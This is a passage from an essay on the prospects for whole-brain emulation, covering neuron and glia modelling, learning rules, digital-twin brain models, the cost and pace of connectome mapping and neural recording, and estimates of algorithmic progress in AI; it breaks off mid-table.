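Aaron Spieler and colleagues later matched the same simulation with a more neuron-like model, the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, which used fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers compared with millions in the earlier networks. The earlier result therefore doesn't prove that each neuron is as complicated as a deep network, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Both groups were also imitating a simulation under artificial input, so it is still unclear how much of this complexity a living brain uses.

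With enough computing power, researchers can build a detailed model, remove one feature at a time to see what changes, and then replace the model with one that behaves the same way and needs less computation. But they learn only which features matter in the model. They still have to examine tissue to find out which channels a real neuron has and where they are.

### Glia, modulators and other missing parts

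Glia, the cells that surround and support neurons, also affect behaviour. The brain has roughly as many glia as neurons, but most brain models leave them out. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues found that this omission can matter. They put larval zebrafish in a virtual world and then stopped the scene from moving when the fish tried to swim. The fish struggled for a while, then gave up.

The team found that each failed attempt made certain neurons release noradrenaline, a neuromodulator. Glial cells responded to it, and their activity built up over repeated failures until it triggered neurons that suppress swimming. Disabling the glia made the fish keep trying for longer, and activating them made the fish stop. A programmer could now add this mechanism to a model with a few lines of code, but no amount of computing would have revealed it from a map of the fish's neurons.

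Biologists have known the wiring of the lobster's stomach circuit for decades, and they have found that different neuromodulators make the same circuit produce different rhythms. A connectome doesn't show which neuromodulators are present at a given moment or how strongly each neuron responds to them.

Each modulator also adds unknown parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system had 734. If ten modulators could each raise or lower every one of those by a different amount, the model would have another 7,340. To estimate them, researchers would have to repeat their recordings in states such as hunger and sleep. Gap junctions add more unknowns, because researchers often can't see them in the electron microscope images used for large connectomes.

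Most of these features might make little difference. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this one of the field's main unresolved questions and propose to settle it in small animals. Researchers would record the activity of a worm, fish or fly, map the wiring and molecules of the same animal, and then test which details they can leave out of a model without making its predictions worse. Computers would run these comparisons quickly, but most of the data for them don't exist yet.

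### The case for modelling every molecule

The physicist Richard Jones takes the most pessimistic view of detail. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a 2014 essay, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Engineers design computers so that the logic doesn't depend on what individual atoms do. That is why someone can copy the logic and ignore the physics.
2. Evolution had no reason to separate the two in brains.
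3. Single-celled organisms process information without any neurons, using proteins that change shape when they bind to other molecules. Neurons contain the same kind of machinery.
4. The basic unit of computation in the brain is therefore the molecule, so an emulation would have to simulate molecules.

If he is right, computers aren't nearly fast enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain down to single molecules would take 10^43 operations a second, which is trillions of trillions of times the speed of El Capitan. Hardware would again be a major obstacle, and scanning would be an even bigger one.

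The usual reply is that molecules are too noisy for their exact behaviour to matter. Suppose a synapse has 100 receptors, each open at random half the time. On average 50 are open, and the number typically varies by about 5, or 10% of the average. A brain that depended on the exact state of each receptor would constantly fail. A modeller can therefore replace the 100 receptors with two numbers, the total number of receptors and the probability that each is open, and add random variation of the right size.

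This is a good reply to step 4, at least for molecular events that last milliseconds. It is less convincing for longer-lasting states, such as the number of receptors, their type and the chemical tags on them. These can stay much the same for hours or longer, and some may store memories. Noise doesn't make them irrelevant, so someone copying a particular brain may have to measure them. The reply therefore lowers the estimate of how much computing an emulation needs far more than the estimate of how much measuring it needs.

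### Why a static model cannot learn

Most of the brain models discussed so far have fixed synapses. In such a model, the state of the neurons h changes at every step, but the synaptic strengths W don't:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), W, input)

An event can affect the model only while the activity it caused continues. Once that activity dies away, the model will respond to the same event tomorrow as if it had never happened. To form a lasting memory, it needs a second equation:

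W(t+1) = W(t) + L(h(t), W(t), chemical signals)

Here L is the learning rule, which a connectome doesn't contain.

Neuroscientists do know some learning rules. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured spike-timing-dependent plasticity between rat neurons in a dish. Modellers usually summarise results like theirs with two curves, where Δt is the time between the two spikes. When the sending neuron fires first, the synapse changes by

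Δw = A₊ · exp(−Δt/τ₊)

and when it fires second, by

Δw = −A₋ · exp(−Δt/τ₋)

Both time constants, τ₊ and τ₋, are typically tens of milliseconds, so spikes more than about a tenth of a second apart have little effect.

This rule doesn't hold everywhere. In 2001, Per Jesper Sjöström, Gina Turrigiano and Sacha Nelson found that some synapses in the cortex strengthen at high firing rates whichever neuron fires first. In 2017, Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported a very different rule in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. There, one long burst of electrical activity in a neuron's dendrites can strengthen synapses active several seconds before or after it. A model that used only the two curves would miss this kind of learning. Neurons also adjust all their synapses together over hours or days to keep their firing within a normal range, and neuromodulators can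 determine whether a synapse changes at all.

Small errors in a learning rule can also grow. If a faulty rule made a synapse 0.1% too strong every hour, and nothing corrected it, the synapse would be more than 6,000 times too strong after a year. Real brains have processes that prevent this, and an emulation would need them too, or it might behave perfectly for ten seconds and still fail within a week.

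Faster computers would let researchers test learning rules over simulated months, but they would still need data to compare the results with. A connectome doesn't show how the connections changed over time. Watching synapses change in a living brain takes as long as the learning does, so an experiment on a memory that takes a month to form lasts at least a month.

### A chip as a test of neuroscience

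Perhaps enough data and computing power would let researchers work out a brain's principles without knowing all these details in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested that idea on a chip that people already understand, the 3,510-transistor MOS 6502 used in early Apple and Atari computers. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours.

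The researchers had better data than any neuroscientist has. They had the complete wiring, could record every transistor at every moment, and could switch off any transistor. They then applied standard neuroscience methods, such as looking for correlations between transistors and comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen.

When Jonas and Kording switched off the chip's transistors one by one, they found some that stopped Donkey Kong from starting but not the other two games. A transistor does a basic job, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game may need that job when another doesn't, so it would be wrong to conclude that these transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong. Other methods picked up the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading and writing, but Jonas and Kording could recognise these only because they already knew the design. None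 of the methods revealed how the chip is organised to process information.

One can object that a chip isn't much like a brain. Losing a single transistor often stops a chip, while brains can lose many neurons without obvious harm, and methods designed for brains may work better on brains than on chips. Still, the study is good evidence that neuroscientists need more than data and computing power to understand the brain. It counts against Bostrom's expectation that better instruments would soon reveal the principles that AI builders need.

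Jonas and Kording's result counts much less against emulation. They ran their experiments on a simulation from Visual6502, a hobbyist project whose members had photographed a real chip, traced its wiring and simulated every transistor. The simulated chip ran the original games, and nobody had to analyse the games to make it work. Hanson proposes to do almost exactly this with brains. But the hobbyists already knew how a transistor behaves, and the same simple rule was good enough for all of them. The brain has thousands of types of cell, and nobody knows the rule for most of them.

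Alan Turing raised a related difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. Testing every possible number at that speed would take more than 600 million years. If nobody can work out a small program by watching it, working out a brain that way looks hopeless. Andrew Thwaites and colleagues discuss what Turing's challenge means for neuroscience in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (2017).

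The wager is weaker than it sounds because it lets people see only the program's inputs and outputs. Anyone who could read the Manchester computer's memory could have copied the program in an afternoon, and a brain scan is at least an attempt to do the equivalent for a brain. Turing could also choose a program whose answers had no obvious pattern, but brains usually respond similarly to similar stimuli, so a model can often predict responses nobody has recorded.

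### Models that learn from recordings

Several groups now rely on that regularity. They record a large amount of brain activity and train a neural network to predict it, without measuring each cell's properties. Stanford University's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025) describes one of the most successful examples, a model of the mouse visual cortex by Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues. They recorded over 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching action films such as *Mad Max*, and trained a shared core network on all of it. They could then use a little extra data from a particular mouse to turn the core into a "digital twin" of that animal.

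The twins predicted how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new films and to kinds of image that weren't in the training data. One twin also predicted where neurons were in the tissue, though the team had trained it only on activity. This is an impressive achievement and a good example of computing power quickly producing a useful brain model once the recordings exist.

But all these tests of activity changed only what the mouse saw, not its brain. In the model, the core network processes the film, and each neuron's activity is a separate reading from that core, so switching off one model neuron has no effect on the others. In a mouse, it could affect thousands. The twin may therefore predict neural activity correctly for every film and still fail to predict how switching off one neuron would affect the rest.

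ZAPBench, a 2025 benchmark by Jan-Matthis Lueckmann, Viren Jain and colleagues, tests how well models predict neural activity across nearly a whole brain. It uses about two hours of calcium recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish as it viewed nine kinds of visual scene. A model receives a short stretch of activity and predicts roughly the next 30 seconds. Its score is the average error in the predicted brightness of each neuron. The benchmark leaves one kind of scene out of training to test whether models can predict activity during a kind they haven't seen.

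The microscope took about one image a second, far too few to show individual spikes. Even a model with no error would predict only slow changes in brightness, and could be wrong about the order in which the neurons fired. The benchmark may become more interesting once a team finishes mapping the connectome of the same fish, because researchers will then be able to measure how much knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

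Choosing a model by how well it predicts ordinary recordings can also favour one that is worse at predicting the effects of an intervention. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares two kinds of network fitted to recordings, with one model neuron for each recorded neuron. One was a standard artificial network, and the other had spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. In the response to the paper's reviewers, the team confirms that the standard network matched ordinary trials better, including trials it hadn't trained on. But the more biological network did better on trials in which the researchers had disturbed the brain with light.

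Fits of this kind are therefore simulations, not emulations, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, though the boundary isn't fixed. A learned model with the measured wiring and a separate unit for every neuron would be a much stronger candidate for emulation, particularly if it correctly predicted the effects of silencing any of those neurons. Training could supply many of its parameters, but the model would still have to learn as the animal does.

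### Digital twins of people

Models of the human brain are further from emulation because researchers can't record most of its neurons individually. Perfil's *Científicos crean 7 mil gemelos digitales del cerebro para investigar tratamientos futuros* describes models that an international team fitted to the brain scans of 6,986 people. Each model divides the brain into 90 regions, so a typical region represents over a hundred million neurons. The individual models matched brain activity better than models based on group averages. They may well be useful for studying dementia, but Agustín Ibáñez, one of the researchers, told Perfil that they don't reproduce thoughts or memories.

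Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts how a person's brain will respond to video, sound and text. According to IBM's *The brain in the machine*, it can sometimes do this for people it has no data on. Those predictions are useful for planning experiments, but they can't be based on anything specific to those people's brains. Takuya Ito, a researcher at IBM, considers the cost and difficulty of collecting brain measurements a central limit on such models.

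Stanford is trying to collect far more data per person. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the university launched its Digital Brain Project on 2 November. Over five years, the project plans to train a model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford won't disclose the amount.

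The project will use two kinds of scanner because neither is good enough alone. Powerful magnetic resonance scanners locate brain activity to about a millimetre but are slow. A wearable helmet measures the brain's magnetic fields to the millisecond but locates activity much less precisely. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model required to match data from both, along with people's behaviour, could reach a higher resolution than either scanner, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

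That hypothesis is bold because each measurement, as in the Fudan group's scans, combines the activity of many neurons. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 30,000. The helmet's better timing can separate groups of neurons that are active at different moments, but not two neurons that contribute equally to both scans. The model could distinguish those two only by making assumptions about how brains work, which would need checking against recordings from individual neurons.

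The project does plan to test its model on conditions left out of training, on other groups' data and against simpler models. It also has the right kind of goal, one that requires a model that gets causes right. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) quotes Daniel Yamins, a Stanford professor, who wants to know where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. Passive scans alone may not provide such a model. As of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit its first volunteers.

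## How fast brain measurement is improving

If missing data are holding up brain emulation, its schedule depends on how quickly laboratories can collect them. Maps of the brain's wiring, which are made from dead tissue, have become much cheaper since about 2010. Recording activity in living animals is improving more slowly and may run into physical limits.

### Mapping a cubic millimetre

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue comes from a project called MICrONS and covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, describe how they made it:

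1. They showed a living mouse films over about a week and recorded the activity of roughly 76,000 neurons.
2. They preserved the brain and cut the same piece of cortex into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row could have ruined the map.
3. Five automated electron microscopes photographed the slices for six months and produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of images.
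4. Programs stitched together about 95 million image tiles, traced the cells through them and found 524 million synapses.
5. People and programs began correcting the tracing, by joining pieces of a neuron that the software had missed and separating neurons it had merged.

The last step, proofreading, is far from finished, even after more than a million corrections. Of the 84,035 neurons the team has separated from each other, only 1,433 have proofread axons, and many of those axons are still incomplete. For one study, the team fully proofread the parts of 85 neurons that lie within the volume.

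Proofreading axons takes most of the time. Each axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. If the average axon needs 500, one person would take about 1,700 years to finish the remaining axons.

The team proofread one neuron completely, but a quarter of its 1,412 output synapses still end on fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. In test samples, the software also missed about 11% of the synapses.

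### The falling cost of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the roundworm cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Schons puts the fruit fly at $214. By these estimates, the cost fell about 165-fold between 1986 and 2025, halving about every five years. If it had halved every two years, as the price of computing roughly did, it would have fallen more than 700,000-fold.

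The pace has been uneven around this average. After mapping the worm, the field made little progress until the 2010s, when image recognition improved and processors got faster.

Mouse neurons still cost about $1,000 each, partly because they are longer. Suppose the software has a 0.001% chance of losing an axon at each slice, and the slices are 40 nanometres thick. An axon that runs straight for one millimetre crosses 25,000 slices, and the chance of tracing it without an error is

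(1 − 0.00001)^25,000 ≈ 78%

For an axon one centimetre long, the chance of tracing it correctly is only 8%. A tracing program good enough for a fly can therefore fail on most of the long axons in a mouse.

Proofreading fly neurons hasn't become much quicker either. The first whole-brain map took about 28 minutes of human work per neuron, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. The male map took about 32 minutes, although it also covers the nerve cord. According to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 29 people spent three years on it. The imaging took only a year on seven electron microscopes, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

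### Software that traces and corrects

The people who mapped the worm had to trace by hand because their computer was too weak, but automatic tracing has since improved very quickly. According to Schons, processing a mouse brain scan on 1,000 graphics processors would have taken 226 years in 2022 and would now take one or two. Chips improving at their usual rate would account for a factor of about five over three years. Better algorithms probably account for most of the remaining factor of 20 to 40.

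The biggest reported gain in proofreading comes from PATHFINDER, a system that Google Research released in 2025. It traces fragments of neurons, looks for ways to join them, and rates how plausible each resulting shape is. In a sample of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors on axons as the best earlier systems. Schons calculates that this would let a person proofread 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, 84 times the previous 800.

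That figure is a projection for a whole mouse brain, based on one sample of cortex, and the starting speed is also an estimate. Researchers still need to confirm the gain in other parts of the brain.

Several smaller improvements have followed:

- Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a program on the corrections that people had made to the male fly map. They estimate that it could give 90% of the benefit of one proofreading procedure at 20% of the cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments automatically, which would have taken a person four years.
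- *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a method that cut manual proofreading time by 33.4%.
- Google Research generated artificial neuron shapes to train its tracing models, which reduced errors by 4.4%. It estimates that this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain.

Huang and colleagues' result also suggests that the cost of proofreading could keep falling, because each map that people correct by hand provides training data for the next program.

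### Expansion and barcodes

Researchers can also map tissue by enlarging it. In expansion microscopy, they embed the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls its parts evenly apart. A light microscope is normally too coarse to follow the thinnest axons, but it can follow them in the expanded tissue.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe LICONN, a method that expands mouse cortex about 16-fold and reveals details down to about 20 nanometres across. It imaged a million cubic microns in six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, and 75 microscopes would take about five. A different system, ExA-SPIM, can image a whole expanded mouse brain in 24 hours per colour, but its images are far too coarse to trace every neuron. The ExA-SPIM microscope costs at most $250,000. If LICONN's microscopes cost about the same, 75 would cost less than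 $20 million.

Expansion also helps researchers measure parameters that ordinary wiring diagrams lack. They can attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins in the expanded tissue, including proteins that distinguish types of synapse. One group has labelled more than 20 proteins in the same sample, though nobody has yet done this for a whole connectome.

The non-profit E11 Bio uses protein labels to reduce proofreading. Its PRISM method uses viruses to give each neuron a random combination of 18 proteins, which act as a barcode. If a program loses track of an axon in a bad patch of images, it can look for the same barcode on the other side. If each protein is simply present or absent, there are 2^18, or about 262,000, possible barcodes. That is far fewer than the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, but a barcode only needs to be unique among neurons the program might confuse.

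PRISM improved the accuracy of automatic tracing eightfold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The team demonstrated it on about 10 million cubic microns, or 1/50,000 of a mouse brain. PRISM requires neurons to make barcode proteins while the animal is alive, so it would be hard to use on people.

Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes a more radical method, Connectome-seq, which avoids tracing altogether. Researchers tag each neuron with a distinctive piece of RNA, and copies are carried to its synapses. They then isolate the synapses and sequence the RNA to see which two tags are together at each one. They have mapped over 1,000 mouse neurons this way. The method shows which neurons connect, but modellers would still need images to get the neurons' shapes.

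### What a mouse connectome would cost

Published estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain differ by a factor of up to 200. The highest comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British medical charity Wellcome. Wellcome recommended a mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, but said proofreading it with the technology of the time might take about 100,000 person-years. Schons gives the report's estimates as $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years for the whole project.

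The imaging estimate is easy to check. It assumes 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Suppose each one records 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, and each voxel is 10 nanometres wide:

500 mm³ ÷ (10 nm)³ = 5 × 10^17 voxels

20 × 200 million = 4 × 10^9 voxels a second

5 × 10^17 ÷ (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

That leaves a year for maintenance and mistakes. But it needs much faster microscopes than those used for MICrONS, which averaged about 25 million pixels a second each, assuming one byte per pixel. Five of them took six months to image one cubic millimetre, so twenty would need over 60 years to image a whole mouse brain. Faster microscopes exist, including some that scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these 91-beam microscopes, at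 least twice as many as Wellcome assumed.

Voxel size also makes a big difference. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) suggests that voxels a few tens of nanometres wide are small enough to follow thin fibres and synapses. With 25-nanometre voxels, the calculation above gives three months instead of four years. Coarser images may be harder to trace, though, which would shift some of the work to proofreading.

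Most of the disagreement is about proofreading, which E11 Bio (2024) put at over 95% of the total cost. Wellcome's figures imply that a person-year of proofreading costs $70,000 to $210,000. Proofreading a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years at PATHFINDER's projected speed. Google Research's figure of 157 person-years saved by reducing errors 4.4% implies a similar total, about 3,600, though both totals probably rest on the same assumptions.

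| Estimate | Proofreading | Whole project | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome (2023) | $7–21 billion | Somewhat more than that | Up to 17 years |
| Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) | Over $1 billion | – | – |
| PATHFINDER's speed at Wellcome's labour costs | About $250–800 million | – | – |
| Schons (2026) | Very little | $100 million | About 5 years |

PATHFINDER alone doesn't reduce the cost to $100 million. Schons's estimate also depends on expansion microscopy and barcodes, and all three have to work together at a scale nobody has tried.

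It may also describe an average brain rather than the first one. Schons's budget, which assumes minimal proofreading, allows $150–250 million for equipment and other start-up costs, plus $30–90 million for each brain, so the first mouse connectome would cost $180–340 million. At the midpoints of these ranges, the average cost per brain would fall to $100 million after five brains.

A mouse connectome for a few hundred million dollars now seems quite plausible, and Wellcome's upper figure looks out of date. A human connectome is much further off. Even at 10 cents per neuron, a thousandth of the current zebrafish cost, it would cost $8.6 billion. Schons calculates that a human brain expanded 24-fold in each dimension would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

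### Recording living neurons

The fruit fly has the best wiring diagrams of any animal its size, but researchers have recorded only about 1,500 clearly separated neurons at once, around 1% of its brain. The larval zebrafish is easier to record because it is transparent, and recordings cover 70–80% of its neurons at about one image a second.

The largest recording in mice covers about one million neurons, or 1.4% of the brain's neurons, at two images a second. Neurons in a rodent's cortex fire about four times a second on average, so a typical neuron fires twice between images, and the recording can't show when. Fine electrodes can detect each firing, but in a few thousand neurons at most. A newer method uses proteins that glow when a neuron's voltage changes. It has recorded over 300 mouse neurons at 400 images a second for more than 20 minutes.

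Larger numbers in news reports are often totals from many animals. *Ανατροπή στη νευροεπιστήμη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, describes a map of activity in 620,000 neurons from mice turning a small wheel to move a circle on a screen. The neurons came from 139 mice, and the electrodes recorded hundreds at a time. Such data are valuable for studying decisions, but they can't show how 620,000 neurons act together in one brain.

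The number of neurons recorded at once has grown exponentially for decades. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that it had doubled about every seven years. The Allen Institute said in May 2026 that capacity had risen about 100-fold in 25 years, or doubled about every 3.8 years. Five years is a reasonable round figure between the two.

The number of neurons recorded would have to double about 6.1 times (log₂(70)) to go from one million to all 70 million in a mouse brain, and 16.4 times to reach the 86 billion in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also account for speed by multiplying the number of neurons by the images per second, up to 200. This measure has risen about 100-fold since 2008. The target is further away by this measure, because the mouse recording has to become 100 times faster as well as 70 times larger.

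| Trend | Doubling time | Years to a whole mouse brain | Years to a whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Stevenson and Kording | 7 years | 43 | 115 |
| Neurons, round figure | 5 years | 31 | 82 |
| Neurons, Allen Institute | 3.8 years | 23 | 62 |
| Neurons × speed, Zanichelli and colleagues | 2.6 years | 33 | 59 |

These dates are probably too early, because they are based on the assumption that deep neurons will be as easy to record as shallow ones. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes have mostly recorded from the cortex, near the surface. A mouse's cortex has only about 8.6 million neurons. After three more doublings, researchers would run out of cortical neurons and have to record the tens of millions elsewhere, most of them in the cerebellum.

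Electrodes can go deeper, but they take up space. If each probe records 300 neurons, recording every neuron in a mouse brain would take about 230,000 probes. A widely used type, Neuropixels, has a shank 0.07 millimetres wide and 0.024 thick. With five millimetres of each shank in the tissue, the probes would have about four times the volume of the brain.

Schons therefore expects whole-brain recording in mice late this century "if at all", and thinks it might take centuries in humans or prove impossible. Researchers also can't make the genetic changes in people that cause neurons to glow, so they rely on implanted electrodes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, which can record perhaps 300 to 1,200 neurons.

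Chemical signals are even harder to record, because biologists have sensors for only a handful of the 500 to 850 known peptides in a mouse brain.

Faster computers help extract brain activity from a recording after the experiment, but they can't make light travel further through living tissue. A preserved brain is much easier to work with, because its slices can be photographed over years and divided among as many microscopes as the laboratory can afford.

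This is why Schons wants to predict activity from structure. He proposes recording activity in two cubic millimetres of brain in each of many mice for about ten hours, then mapping the same tissue with its proteins labelled. One cubic millimetre would come from a fixed list of regions, so that researchers could compare animals, and the other from a different part of the brain each time. A program would learn how a neuron's structure relates to its activity and predict the activity of neurons that nobody had recorded. A 2021 experiment offers some early support, having found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength.

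Schons calls the idea unproven and doesn't know whether it would take 100 or 10,000 cubic-millimetre-hours of recording. He thinks costs could fall to between $0.5 million and $5 million per cubic millimetre. If each cubic millimetre were recorded for ten hours, the data would cost between $5 million and $5 billion. MICrONS cost about $100 million for one cubic millimetre, mostly to map the wiring.

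### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues think that probably fewer than 5,000 people work on brain emulation, even counting overlapping areas. MICrONS lists about 100 contributors and the FlyWire consortium about 300, whereas thousands of scientists worked on the Human Genome Project. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over the past ten years, a small fraction of what Apple spent on research and development.

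The largest recent programme for mapping mammalian brains is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. That is about 2% of Wellcome's lowest estimate for proofreading a mouse brain, but more than Schons's estimate for a whole connectome. Changes in the agency's priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected the programme's most prominent project, a $33 million plan led by Harvard to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. The technical work appears to be continuing without the agency's support.

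Other funders are paying for some of the tools. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes its 2024 grant to the laboratory to work towards complete maps of vertebrate and mammalian brains. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (October 2026) reports on a project by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the female fly connectome. He wants to make the same high-speed imaging available across biology.

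## Measured rates of algorithmic progress and whether they carry over

Software in several other fields has improved much faster than brain measurement, and some optimists expect brain emulation software to improve at similar rates. Their examples include chess programs, mathematical solvers and, more recently, language models.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared how much better software and better hardware had improved performance in logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. She found that the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, with hardware probably responsible for half. Some programs for an optimisation problem called mixed integer programming had doubled in speed every year.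 In contests for solving Boolean satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle, programs improved by only 5% to 15% a year.

Grace warned that figures like these tend to be optimistic. People are more likely to write about the algorithms that improved fastest. Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than others, especially when developers use the measurements as targets. For example, it is easy to measure how well a program recognises speech in one setting, but hard to measure how many settings it works in.

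### Less computing for the same score

AI researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and working out how much less computing later programs need to reach it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that training an image classifier to match AlexNet took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, in two later studies, the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 9 months for image classifiers and every 8.4 months for language models. The second figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. People often round it to a threefold gain in efficiency per year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times per year, also from a 2024 study.

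Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

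e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The three families gave very different values of k, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using a simpler method. For each of a series of capability levels, the paper takes the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least computing and draws a line through them. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction a year in the computing needed, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

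The rates behind those averages vary widely, from a twofold reduction a year at one level to almost 30,000-fold at another. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that later models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and the author agreed that this was an important limitation. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold.

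| Measure | Reduction in computing per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| Image classifiers, 2022 study | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The last range is the author's 80% interval for the forecast, and the others come from 95% confidence intervals.

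Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks algorithmic progress is likely several-fold a year, with a best guess of tenfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at the cost of running finished models and attributes about a threefold reduction a year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies.

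MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers catch up with a level of performance that somebody has already reached. Catching up is often easier than reaching it first, because an existing model can produce training data for the next one. Developers of the first brain emulation will have no earlier emulation to learn from, so the catch-up rate is a poor guide to when they will succeed.

### Gains that need large computers

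Some of the progress in AI algorithms depended on having more computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier language study implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that others from the literature would add less than another tenfold, leaving most of the gain unexplained.

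Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, which replaced an older network type, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about 8-fold when the two networks had to reach an easy target to 29-fold for a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of 2023's models and added the effect of a better balance between model size and training data. The transformer and the better balance together made up 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, since their LSTM experiments used less than a millionth of the computing of 2023's models.

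If these estimates are right, the rate of algorithmic progress a laboratory sees depends on the size of the models it trains. A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain over the same period is about 1.5-fold a year. A laboratory that trained only small models would have seen at most the slower rate.

Other evidence supports this. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three improvements that help at any size together reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.5, while the largest advances reduced it 10- to 50-fold, but only in big models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study of 809 language models, attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of training computation. There is at least one exception among small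 models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

This work gives some support to the idea that software follows hardware in AI. Larger computers made certain designs far more valuable, and developers sometimes needed those computers to find out that a design worked.

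Epoch AI thinks better training data may explain even more of the progress than scale does. One source of such data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation.

### Which parts of emulation could improve this quickly

People who develop solvers or language models have an agreed way to score their work, can try a new idea using only computer time, and soon find out whether it worked. Some work on brain emulation is like this too.

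| Task | Score | What a trial needs | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a given model faster | Computing time per second of brain activity | A computer | Minutes to hours |
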